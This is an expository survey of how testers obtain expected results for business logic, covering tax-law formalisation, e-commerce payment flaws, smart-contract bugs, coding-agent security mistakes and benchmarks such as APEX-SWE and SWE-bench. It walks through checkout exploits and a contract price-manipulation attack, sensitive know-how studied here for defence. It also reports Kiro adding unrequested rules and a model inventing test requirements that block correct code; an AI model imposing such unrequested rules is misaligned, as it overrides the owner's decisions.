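Writing relations by hand is slow, and the law changes every year, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to translate 33 plain-English tax properties into formal logic. Given two examples, it made one or two mistakes per property on average, and it did worse on complex ones. Sometimes it copied the "at least" sign from an example when the property required the opposite, and a test built on that reversed relation would reject correct programs.

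Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built Synedrion, a system of several AI models. One acts as a tax expert and turns IRS text into structured rules and function descriptions. Others write and review the code, and another devises metamorphic tests and returns any failures for repair. The hardest of six tasks was calculating tax and penalties on retirement payments. The table shows the average share of tests that ten generated programs passed on that task, with the worst program's share in brackets.

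| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the code | 2% (0%) | 29% (14%) |
| Tax expert, coders and reviewer | 62% (45%) | 85% (78%) |
| The same, with relations between two taxpayers | 68% (55%) | 90% (86%) |
| The same, with rates of change | 75% (69%) | 95% (93%) |

Most of the improvement came before any metamorphic test, when the models organised the legal text and reviewed the code. The tests then helped most with the worst programs. For this task, adding the rate-of-change tests raised usage from about 111,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, to about 450,000. The researchers still needed an oracle to measure these results, so they wrote a reference calculation by hand for the 2021 rules, tested it at thresholds and compared parts of it with existing tools. They acknowledge that it may still contain mistakes.

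*Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method that would not need that reference in use. A model would update last year's program from new IRS publications, and the result would be treated as correct once it passed every metamorphic test. The flat-tax example shows why that standard is too lenient. In trials on three calculations, GPT-4's highest-ranked programs were between 48% and 100% accurate when the model had last year's code, so some would have needed much more checking.

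These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at many programming tasks. Tax is still difficult for the newer models, at least when they prepare returns themselves. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tests agents by giving them an empty return and a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific questions they ask. Of the nine models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right, in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score for the final result, 81.8%. An agent that knows the law can still fail this test if it doesn't ask about something the taxpayer left out.

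Other researchers have models translate the law into logic programs, which derive answers from explicit rules. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), smaller models solved at most a handful of cases this way without examples, while every larger model solved at least 10%. For OpenAI's o3, this method worked best of those tried. A faithful translation could serve as an oracle if people agree on what the law means.

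### Different readings of one provision

In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues gave fifteen teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. These categories are independent, so a debtor with all three needs advice on each.

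Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought enrolling in school would cancel a debt from fraud. The law students generally understood the provision, but they often left out of their outlines and flowcharts what to do about a person with more than one debt, so their partners had to guess. The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools.

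Under the excerpt, a debtor can also escape a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a phrase the statute leaves to the courts to interpret. Six of the nine computer-science teams left the user to interpret the phrase, and one omitted it, so its tool treated every student loan as inescapable. Five of the six mixed teams turned the courts' standards into strict tests, and the sixth referred the user to a lawyer. The teams were students working for a few hours, so professional teams may well do better. But a metamorphic relation written by any of these teams would probably have contained the same misreading as its program.

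*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) treats every encoding of a law as an interpretation. Only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and only of provisions disputed before it. In an experiment the paper describes, three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into formal rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning.

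That figure probably overstates the disagreement. In *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on the experiment, gauntlet173 points out that coders can write a provision differently while reading it the same way. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. The bankruptcy tools are better evidence because the differences there led to wrong advice.

### Company rules without a published source

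Comparing taxpayers works because a written source specifies who qualifies and what changes when they do. Other public programmes also have such sources. A 2024 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, described deriving relations from Pennsylvania's benefits eligibility handbooks.

Some companies have comparable documents, such as the terms of a promotion or a table of who may approve which payments. If the table requires a director's signature for purchases above $10,000, a tester can raise an order from $9,000 to $11,000 and expect an extra approval step. No one seems to have published a count of how many pricing and approval rules companies write down this precisely. A tester could not write such a test from the two-line coupon request or from a ticket asking for fee reversals to "work like the old one".

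A written rule may also need more explanation than it contains. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legal rules, draws on interviews in a French government administration. Lawyers there turned statutes into detailed specifications for programmers, who often never read the statutes. The specifications were often insufficient or ambiguous, and the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to get the calculations right. In a company, the person who knows the rule may have left, like the product owner behind the fee-reversal ticket.

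## Payments between a shop, a customer and a payment service

Many online shops use a payment service such as PayPal to collect money. The shop and the payment service keep separate records, neither can see the other's code, and the customer's browser carries many of the messages between them. The integration code has to keep the two sets of records consistent. Discount policies differ from shop to shop, but nearly every owner wants this code to ensure that customers pay for what they receive.

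Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), examined two popular shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, and the code that connected them to PayPal, Amazon Payments and Google Checkout. A NopCommerce shop that used PayPal's simplest method handled an order in five steps:

1. The customer clicks the checkout button. The shop saves the order with a number and a total, and marks it as pending.
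2. The shop redirects the browser to PayPal, with the order number and the total in the web address.
3. The customer pays. PayPal records the payment and sends the browser back to the shop with a transaction number.
4. The shop's server contacts PayPal directly and gets the details of that transaction, including the order number and the amount.
5. The shop looks up the order, checks that it is still pending, and marks it as paid.

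In step 5 the shop never compares the amount paid with the order's total. The total passes through the customer's browser in step 2, so the customer can change it. The researchers set up their own shop, ordered an item for $17.76 and paid $1.76. The shop marked the order as paid, and its invoice showed a payment of $17.76.

### The rule for a completed payment

Wang and colleagues defined a rule that should hold at the end of any checkout. A shop should mark an item as paid if and only if it owns the item, the customer's money is certain to reach the shop's account, the payment is for this item and counts only once, and the amount equals the price. The flaws they found violated different parts of this rule.

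| Shop program and payment method | What a dishonest customer could do | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| NopCommerce, PayPal Standard | Lower the amount on the way to PayPal | The amount equals the price |
| NopCommerce, Amazon Simple Pay | Pay a seller account of their own | The money reaches this shop |
| Interspire, PayPal Express | Pay for a cheap order and collect an expensive one | The payment is for this order |
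| Interspire, PayPal Standard | Use one payment notice for many orders | The payment counts once |
| Interspire, Google Checkout | Add items to the basket after starting to pay | The payment covers these items |

The Amazon flaw in NopCommerce is the most instructive, because nobody tampered with a message. Amazon and the shop both signed their messages digitally, which proves who sent them and that nobody has altered them. But anyone could open a seller account at Amazon. Suppose a customer opens one under the name Mark and places order 123 at Jeff's shop. He then sends Amazon a payment request for order 123 with Mark's signature, naming Jeff's shop as the place to return to afterwards. He pays, and the money goes to Mark. Amazon sends Jeff's shop a signed notice that the payment for order 123 is complete. The shop verifies Amazon's signature, finds its own order 123 pending, and ships the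 goods.

Amazon had correctly reported a real payment, and the shop had correctly checked that the report came from Amazon. The report included the email address of the seller who received the money, but Amazon never documented that shops needed to check it, and NopCommerce didn't ask shop owners for their own address during installation. Each company could reasonably have assumed that the other was handling this unstated requirement, and testing either program alone would not have exposed the problem.

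Some of the other flaws were ordinary mistakes, each in a single program. Interspire's code for the same Amazon service never verified Amazon's signature, so a customer could forge the notice. Amazon's toolkit verified signatures, but it used a certificate from whatever web address the message supplied.

The researchers also placed at least eight orders at real shops, with a lawyer's guidance, and afterwards paid what they owed, cancelled the orders or returned the goods. Only one shop, a small one on about its 175th order, noticed a problem and wrote to ask for the missing $9.74. Buy.com, which had over 12 million customers, shipped an alcohol tester without payment. When the researchers explained this to customer service, it replied that the company's records showed a charge of $5.99. The companies later fixed all the flaws.

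### Checking the rule automatically

A tool can search for violations of the payment rule by itself, because checking the rule requires no expected output. Wang and colleagues rebuilt part of Interspire's checkout as a small model and had a verification tool explore what a dishonest customer could do in up to six requests. The tool took about six minutes for each of the four payment methods. It found every flaw they had found by hand in that program, as well as a simpler way to carry out one of the attacks.

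This result is much better than the one from testing general properties of a price, where both coupon programs passed every check. The payment rule is stricter because it compares two sets of records that should match. It also holds for almost any shop, so the researchers could write it without asking an owner.

The version of the rule they gave the tool was incomplete. It required every order marked as paid to have a payment of the right amount, to the right shop, that no earlier order had used. It didn't connect an item to the shop that owned it, so the tool would have missed a flaw at the retailer JR.com, where a customer could create an Amazon payment button for one of the shop's items at a price they chose. The tool also didn't check that orders were marked as paid once customers had paid for them, so a shop that took payments and never marked an order as paid would have passed. With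 seven requests instead of six, the tool ran out of memory on most of the payment methods, so longer attacks could have remained.

Even the complete rule uses the shop's price without checking it. If an order should cost 40.97 but the checkout charges 42.47, and the customer pays that amount, the payment still satisfies the rule.

### What integration code has to satisfy

Developers can test most integration code for a few general properties. One is that a repeated message has no second effect. Payment services often send a notice again when they get no reply, and the shop must not ship the goods twice. If s is the shop's records and apply(m, s) is the records after message m, then

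apply(m, apply(m, s)) = apply(m, s)

A program can ignore every repeated payment notice and still be wrong about which notices are repeats. If it ignores any notice with the same customer and amount as an earlier one, a customer who buys two 25.00 gift cards on different days receives only one.

The test can also be too narrow. Interspire would have passed if the tester had only repeated the message, because it ignored a notice when the order was no longer pending. But if the notice contained no order number, Interspire took the number from a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the customer's browser. A customer could therefore obtain one genuine notice with a blank order number, change the cookie, and send the same notice again for the next order. To catch this, a tester would have to change the cookie as well as repeat the message.

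Another property is that money is conserved, meaning that what leaves one account arrives in another, less any fees. This can hold even when a payment is wrong. It held for the researchers' $1.76 payment, and it holds when a program pays the wrong supplier.

Data should also survive conversion and back. The shop converts an order into the payment service's format, and converting it back should give the original order:

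decode(encode(x)) = x

Suppose the payment service expects dollar amounts in cents but yen amounts in whole yen. A shop program that multiplies every amount by 100 when it sends and divides by 100 when it receives will charge 50,000 yen for a 500-yen order, even though the amounts it reads back will always match the ones it started with.

Finally, messages should match the declared format, such as a positive number for the amount and a three-letter code for the currency. A program that sends the full price instead of the discounted one still meets this requirement, since both prices are positive numbers.

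One wrong program can satisfy all four properties. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its program refunds 61.17 to a customer who returns an order on day 45. The shop's account falls by 61.17 and the customer's rises by the same amount. A second copy of the refund request has no effect, the amount survives conversion, and the message has the right format. But the customer wasn't entitled to the refund, and a tester can learn that only from the shop's return policy. Similarly, in an approval workflow, a tester can check that somebody approves each payment before it leaves, but can't check that the person was allowed to approve it without knowing the approval rules.

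### A count of flaws in smart contracts

The best evidence of how many real flaws general checks miss comes from smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and hold and transfer digital money automatically. A bug in one can let strangers take the money, so companies pay people to look for bugs, and the results are often public.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 516 serious bugs for *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023). Of these, 462 came from 113 contests in which auditors competed to find flaws before a contract's release, and 54 came from reports on contracts already in use. The researchers kept the 385 bugs that an outside user could exploit through the contract itself, then checked them against the 17 kinds of bug covered by 37 published detection tools. They counted a bug as detectable if any tool covered its kind,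 which assumes that the tools never make mistakes.

Even so, 306 of the 385 bugs (79.5%) could not be detected by any of the tools. As a check, the researchers ran two of the tools, and neither found any of the 306. The table shows what kinds of bugs these were.

| Kind of bug beyond the tools | Audit contests | Contracts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation of the business formula | 72 | 3 |
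| Related records not updated together | 49 | 4 |
| Bugs specific to one contract | 44 | 5 |
| Two users or assets with the same identity | 43 | 1 |
| A sequence of steps that avoids an access check | 25 | 8 |
| Interference between processes that should not overlap | 22 | 2 |
| A price that an attacker can manipulate | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 271 | 35 |

The manipulated prices resemble the checkout flaws, because each contract follows its own rules. Zhang and colleagues illustrate them with an example based on an attack that cost the lender Deus Finance $3.1 million. Bob has deposited 100 ether (a digital currency), worth $400,000, and borrowed $100,000. If his debt exceeds 80% of the value of his deposit, anyone may repay the debt and take the deposit. The lending contract calculates the price of ether by dividing an exchange's dollar holdings by its ether holdings. The exchange at first holds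 $400,000 and 100 ether, so the price is $4,000.

The exchange keeps the product of its two holdings constant. An attacker gives it 100 ether and receives 200,000 dollars, since 100 × 400,000 = 200 × 200,000. The calculated price is now 200,000 / 200, or $1,000. Bob's deposit appears to be worth $100,000, and 80% of that is less than his debt. The attacker repays Bob's $100,000 debt, takes his ether, which is worth $400,000, and reverses the trade. The exchange worked as designed throughout. It also offered a safer way to look up prices, but developers often avoided it because it cost more.

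The 79.5% applies to the bugs in the sample, not to all the bugs that programmers make. Developers may well have run such tools before the contests and fixed what they found, which would leave mainly the bugs that tools miss. Future tools could still find some of the 306. The researchers believe that five of the seven kinds, about 60% of the bugs, have enough in common for someone to write a general check. They built some simple search tools on this basis and used them, along with some manual work, to find 15 critical new bugs.

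The remaining 40% are the wrong formulas and the bugs specific to one contract. The researchers see no general check for these, because a tester has to know what each contract is meant to do. One of the 37 tools checks for conservation of money, meaning that the total of an asset across all parties stays the same. That check would reject correct lending contracts, because the total of any one asset in them rises and falls in normal use.

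All of these tools date from 2022 or earlier. An AI model can now compare a contract with its documentation, much as the human auditors did, without anyone first building the rule into a tool. Models have become very good at finding flaws in other software. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That result may not carry over fully to contracts because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, security flaws in traditional software take a limited number of forms, whereas a flaw in a contract is often a wrong result. Models can probably find many of the 306 bugs where the documentation gives the intended formula, but where it doesn't, a model has to guess what the owner wanted.

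### Balances sent by the player

In March 2026 DryRun Security published a test of three coding agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game with a high-score list. The specifications were realistic, and the prompts contained no advice on security. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 changes the agents submitted had at least one security flaw, and that DryRun counted 143 issues in total.

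In all three agents' versions of the game, the server accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's browser without checking them. This is the same mistake as in the $1.76 payment. The game works normally for honest players, and a false balance of 1,000,000 would pass a check for format or negative values. Almost every owner would agree that players shouldn't set their own balance, but this rule is seldom written in a specification.

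Other flaws were in how parts of the program connected. Every version contained code to limit how often a user could send requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. In the game, the agents wrote correct login checks for ordinary requests but left them off the live connection used for multiplayer games. Testing the login check alone would not have revealed this flaw.

DryRun found and counted the flaws with a tool it sells for reviewing code changes, so it has an interest in a high number. Its report also recommends that kind of analysis. All three models are now several releases old. The finding about balances is more convincing than the total because it concerns a specific flaw that appeared in all three agents' code and that any programmer can recognise.

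### Integration tasks in APEX-SWE

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents directly on integration work. Mercor, which also sells training data to AI developers, built it with Cognition, which makes a coding agent. The benchmark has 100 private and 25 public integration tasks, and a separate set of tasks on diagnosing failures.

Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* outlines an integration task in which the agent receives only a short title and has to fetch the full requirements from a project tracker. The agent then collects data from a shop system, a support desk, a customer database and other running services, and writes one program that produces a report on customers' journeys. Software engineers with at least three years' experience wrote the tasks, and each task had to have a human-written solution that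 passed all the tests.

An agent has an hour per attempt. Tests then query the services to check whether the right records, files or messages exist. Kottamasu and colleagues report the share of tasks passed, averaged over three attempts. A separate AI model grades each solution against a rubric, a list of written criteria, but these grades don't count towards the ranking. The two methods can give very different results. Kimi K2 Instruct earned 75.0% on the integration rubrics but passed only 18.3% of the tasks. The benchmark's website, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, conflicts with the paper because it describes rubric grading instead.

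*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for the best integration score, 50.7%, at the launch in March 2026. By September, Mercor listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.1%, Gemini 3.6 Flash at 64.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 64.0%.

Among the earlier models, about half the failures came from agents that didn't check their work. In one task, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a program to email a warning about products that were running out. The program sent the email, but listed three products instead of six. The tests caught this because they contained the right number.

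For *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) read the tests for all 25 public integration tasks to see whether they compare the agent's output with the data it should come from. The tests check all of that data in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. A solution with wrong data could therefore pass in 13 tasks. Most of those 13 involve collections of records, while most of the fully checked tasks involve a single record or value.

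One task is to upload users.csv to a storage service under a path that includes the date. Its six tests check that the program runs and that a non-empty file in the right format appears in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty programs that passed all six. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third uploaded all the users with scrambled email addresses. A program for another task, archiving support tickets, also passed its tests, although it never contacted the support system and uploaded a table with column headings but no rows. The tests for the customer-journey report check that its figures agree with each other, but not with the customers' records.

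The researchers ran faulty programs for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the rest by reading the tests. They also didn't count how many of the agents' passing solutions contained wrong data, so the scores may be too high by an unknown amount. They fixed the user-file test by adding one check that the uploaded rows match users.csv. The check rejected all three faulty programs and accepted the human-written one. The instructions already told the agent to upload that file, so the test's author could have written the check without asking anyone what the owner wanted.

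## Expected results written by a model from a business requirement

A language model can read instructions like the ones for the user-file task and work out what the output should be, so it might supply the expected results that testers of business logic lack. The model writes the check from a requirement in plain English.

### Ten bugs rewritten as requirements

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs that includes both the faulty and the repaired code. For each bug, they compared the two versions and described the change in behaviour as a business requirement, in the non-technical, somewhat ambiguous language that stakeholders tend to use. They also wrote their own oracle, called REQ, from the repaired code.

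Five language models then received the requirement, along with the class name and method signature that the code needed to compile. Each model had to write an oracle in Java without seeing the program or any example of its inputs and outputs. The researchers ran the oracles on test cases they had made by hand. They compared the results with REQ to see whether a model understood the requirement as they meant it, and with the library's actual code to see whether the oracle would suit regression tests of that program.

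| Oracle written by | Agreement with REQ | Agreement with the library |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B (nine bugs) | 66.2% | 64.4% |
| The researchers (REQ) | – | 95.8% |

Four of the five models agreed more with REQ than with the library, as expected of models given only the requirement. Even the best oracle was wrong in about one case in nine, and a test built on such a case would reject a correct program.

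Ma and Eisty had ChatGPT 5.1 rate each requirement from 1 to 5 for technicality and for ambiguity, and found no reliable correlation between either rating and any model's accuracy. This is weak evidence against a correlation because it comes from only ten bugs. The strongest correlation was −0.50, for technicality, with a 95% interval from about −0.86 to 0.19, so a large effect is still possible.

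Every model wrote a perfect oracle for a time-zone bug, although its requirement was among the most ambiguous. Several models had trouble with the clearest and least technical requirement, which was about which whitespace to keep. Ma and Eisty suggest that models do well when the required behaviour resembles common code and badly when it involves steps such as counting digits.

The hardest bug concerned how many digits a decimal number can have before the program stores it in a larger format. In its rating, ChatGPT described that requirement as clear in concept but with "vague thresholds". The models may have failed partly because they had to guess a number, just as a programmer would have to guess the $50 limit for fee reversals.

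All ten bugs come from one library of string and number utilities, so only the wording of the requirements has much to do with business. The models are also old, and current ones would probably score higher. Better models would not remove the main limitation, which is that Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement from the known repair and so could include most of the right behaviour. The shop owner who asked for a member discount and a coupon had not worked out how to combine them. A model writing the expected result from that request would still have to pick 42.47 or 40.97, and either would look plausible.

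### Properties taken from documentation

A model can also write properties instead of exact results. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (ICML 2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues call their version X-PBT. They ran model-written property-based tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private test suite failed a property.

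A model might write properties that favour its own programs, so the researchers also had the models test each other's programs. The failure rates were similar. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the reference solutions, which the benchmarks treat as correct.

The tasks in these benchmarks are short functions whose descriptions contain nearly everything a programmer needs, so a model that reads the description carefully can find mistakes that a handful of examples don't reveal. The rates can't be applied to requests that leave out much of what the requester wants.

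With real software, the model has to find the requirements in documentation and code, as the agent that Maaz and colleagues ran on Python packages did. In a small sample of its reports, 56% were valid bugs, so the true rate could be between about 42% and 70%. Ranking the reports helped. When a model scored them all against a list of criteria, 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug.

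One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution sometimes returned negative values because of rounding. The distribution's definition rules out negative values, so there was no need to ask the developers. In the false alarms over the Easter dates and LookupDict, the agent had instead inferred a rule from a name or from ordinary usage.

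A good manual lets a model write an oracle for exact results. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent tested cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule, by reading its manual page and writing a 92-line Python program that computes when a job should run. For a job set for every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on a Monday as a run time, which contradicts the manual.

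Many failures of such tests are still false alarms. The researchers examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures from one round of the agent's tests and judged only 9 to be real. They counted a failure as false if the test expected the wrong thing, including when the documentation left the behaviour open. Maintainers rejected few of the reports the researchers filed, but somebody had to separate the bugs from the false alarms before filing.

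### Wrong programs that expose a loose property

Some systems have one agent write a program while another writes properties the program should satisfy and reports any violations. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025) describes one that revises the program until it satisfies every property or the budget runs out. If the properties are too loose, the system can stop with a program that satisfies them but is wrong.

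Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built a system called PROBE to tighten properties. It works in these steps:

1. A planning agent finds out which inputs are valid from the code's own error checks. If a covariance function rejects lists of different lengths, the test will use only lists of equal length.
2. The planner looks for rules in the documentation and in related functions. For instance, a standard deviation should equal the square root of the variance. It has to give evidence for each rule.
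3. A second agent, the generator, turns the rule into a property-based test and runs it on the real program.
4. If the test fails, a third agent, the validator, decides whether the fault lies in the test code, the property or the program. A fault in the program becomes a bug report.
5. If the test passes, the validator tries to write a program that is wrong but still satisfies the property.
6. If that program passes the test, the property is too loose. The planner tightens it, and the process returns to step 3.

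The loop stops when the validator's wrong program fails the test, when it can't write one, or after a set number of rounds.

If the only property required of a sorting function is that its output is in order, the validator could write a program that ignores the input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length. The planner then rules this program out by adding the condition that the output must contain the same elements as the input.

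Let S be the set of correct input–output pairs and A the set of pairs that a property accepts. A valid property never rejects correct behaviour, so A contains S. When a wrong program passes, the planner learns of a part of A that lies outside S. Adding another valid property removes pairs from A, but none that belong to S.

Li and colleagues measured the strength of the tests with mutants, which are copies of a program in which a tool has introduced a small fault. On 82 functions with 695 mutants, tests written by Qwen3-80B alone caught 68.2% of the mutants, tests from PROBE with the same model caught 78.0%, and tests from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 caught 70.8%. In a separate comparison, removing the step that uses wrong programs lowered PROBE's score by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

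The researchers also reported 56 problems in widely used Python libraries. Developers confirmed 45 and had fixed 32. They resolved five by changing the documentation instead of the code, to avoid breaking programs that relied on the existing behaviour. In those five cases, the test had correctly revealed a mismatch between the documentation and the code, and the developers decided which to keep.

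Step 5 works only if the validator can determine that its program is wrong. It can do this for sorting, because a list that has lost elements isn't a sorted version of the input. It can't do this for a checkout that subtracts the coupon before applying the percentage discount, because that program passes the general checks on a price and is wrong only for some shops. If the validator marks the program as wrong, the tightened property will reject it even for a shop that wants that order, and if the validator accepts it, the property stays as loose as it was.

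PROBE made this kind of mistake even though it had documentation. The mathematics library SymPy has a function that compares two expressions and returns "<", "=" or ">". From the function's short description, PROBE inferred that x² should count as less than x³. But the function is used for calculating limits and sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and all positive powers of x belong to the same class. Three doctoral students checked 20 PROBE tests, and this was the only one whose property they judged invalid.

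### One model writing both the code and its tests

A model that misreads a business requirement can repeat the mistake in both the program and its tests. Suppose a coding model and a reviewing model each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults, in which case the review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are likely to miss mostly the same faults because they share training data. Without a specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

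Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected faulty programs that five models had written for benchmark tasks, then asked the same models for tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when requested in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when the model started a new conversation with only the task description.

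Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. In a related comparison, models that saw both the description and the code did barely better than models that saw only the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't help.

A model that writes expected results afresh from the requirement avoids copying mistakes from its code, but it may still misread the requirement in the same way. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes and revises its own tests. Most of the failed programs passed the agent's tests but failed hidden ones.

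A stronger model working from a precise specification may avoid the problem. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, each with ten written requirements, and repeated this five times. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so no shared misreading appeared. But the model's own tests were incomplete, catching 85% of 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services. Tests by a second copy of the model in a fresh conversation caught 95%, and tests by GPT-5.5 caught 85%. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task, so this doesn't show that another company's model is useless as a checker.

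Sion and April had also left some points open in the specification of one service, which stored documents and took payments. The second copy of Claude often noticed that the specification didn't say whether upper and lower case should count as the same in other alphabets, or whether the code that identifies a repeated payment could be empty. Neither model asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, the question a business owner would care about most.

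The model sometimes filled gaps in the specification without asking. For example, it wrote tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer can't encode. Those tests blocked a correct program in two runs.

### Kiro

Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon, produces a written specification before it writes code. The user describes a feature, and a model turns the description into numbered requirements of the form "When X happens, the system shall do Y." Kiro then derives testable properties from those requirements.

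Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives the example of a car sales app. The requirement is that the app shows a car in a user's list of favourites after the user adds it. Kiro turns this into a property for any user and any car, and tests it on many generated combinations. When a test fails, Kiro looks for the smallest example that still fails. According to Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, the developer can then correct the code, the specification or the test.

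Testing the property checks the code against the text of the requirement. A program that puts every car in every user's favourites also satisfies the property, and nothing in the requirement rules it out. According to the documentation, a program can misbehave and still pass if the property is too weak or wrong.

Amazon later added a step to Kiro that checks the text of requirements for ambiguity before any code exists. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that a model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a reasoning program groups the translations that mean the same thing. If they fall into a few distinct groups, the requirement probably has more than one reading. For example, the model translates "remove the record" sometimes as deleting the record and sometimes as only hiding it, so Kiro asks the user which is right.

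The reasoning program also finds contradictions, such as one rule that puts orders on backorder when stock runs out and another that forbids backorders, and it can find situations that no rule covers.

These methods test whether a text is clear and consistent, but they can't establish whether it describes what the owner wants. The Kiro team writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". To find out what the user intends, Kiro shows examples of behaviour that the requirements allow or forbid and that a model judges surprising. For the fee reversals, one example might be an advisor refunding a $5,000 fee without approval. A compliance officer who saw this would spot the missing rule, but Kiro would show it only if the model judged it surprising.

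The test for ambiguity has a similar weakness. If the model reads the coupon request the same way every time, its translations agree and Kiro treats the requirement as clear, even though two shop owners might read it differently. Amazon's account of the method doesn't report how often the questions uncover a real misunderstanding.

Kiro can also add its own rules. In the team's example, a property owner wants to delete a property from a rental platform. The original requirements don't mention tenants, but the revised ones block the deletion if the property has active leases. Many platforms would want this rule, but an owner who has just sold a building with tenants in it may need to delete that building from the platform. The user can change the text, but can also let a model answer Kiro's questions. If a model answers them, the new requirements may contain business decisions that nobody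 at the company has made.

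## Hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A tester can avoid guessing the expected results by taking them from a change that a software project has already accepted. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, does this with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an *issue*, a report of a problem, that a programmer fixed in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that usually includes tests. A coding agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The programmer's fix is the reference solution, and the programmer's tests are *hidden tests*, which are used to grade the agent's change but are not shown to the agent.

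OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. An agent solves a task only if its change passes both sets.

The programmer wrote the first set of tests to confirm one fix, after choosing that fix's function names, error messages and return values. Inside the project, the tests can safely rely on those choices because they only run on that fix and later versions of it. When the tests grade somebody else's fix, each choice they rely on becomes an unstated requirement.

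*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The issue describes a date field that crashes when someone submits a very large year, and the requested fix is to stop the crash. The hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

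OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

SWE-bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, has larger tasks in several programming languages, 731 of them public. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task description, based on the hidden tests, and specified the interfaces that the tests use. This was meant to stop the tests from rejecting a valid solution because it used a different name.

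### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

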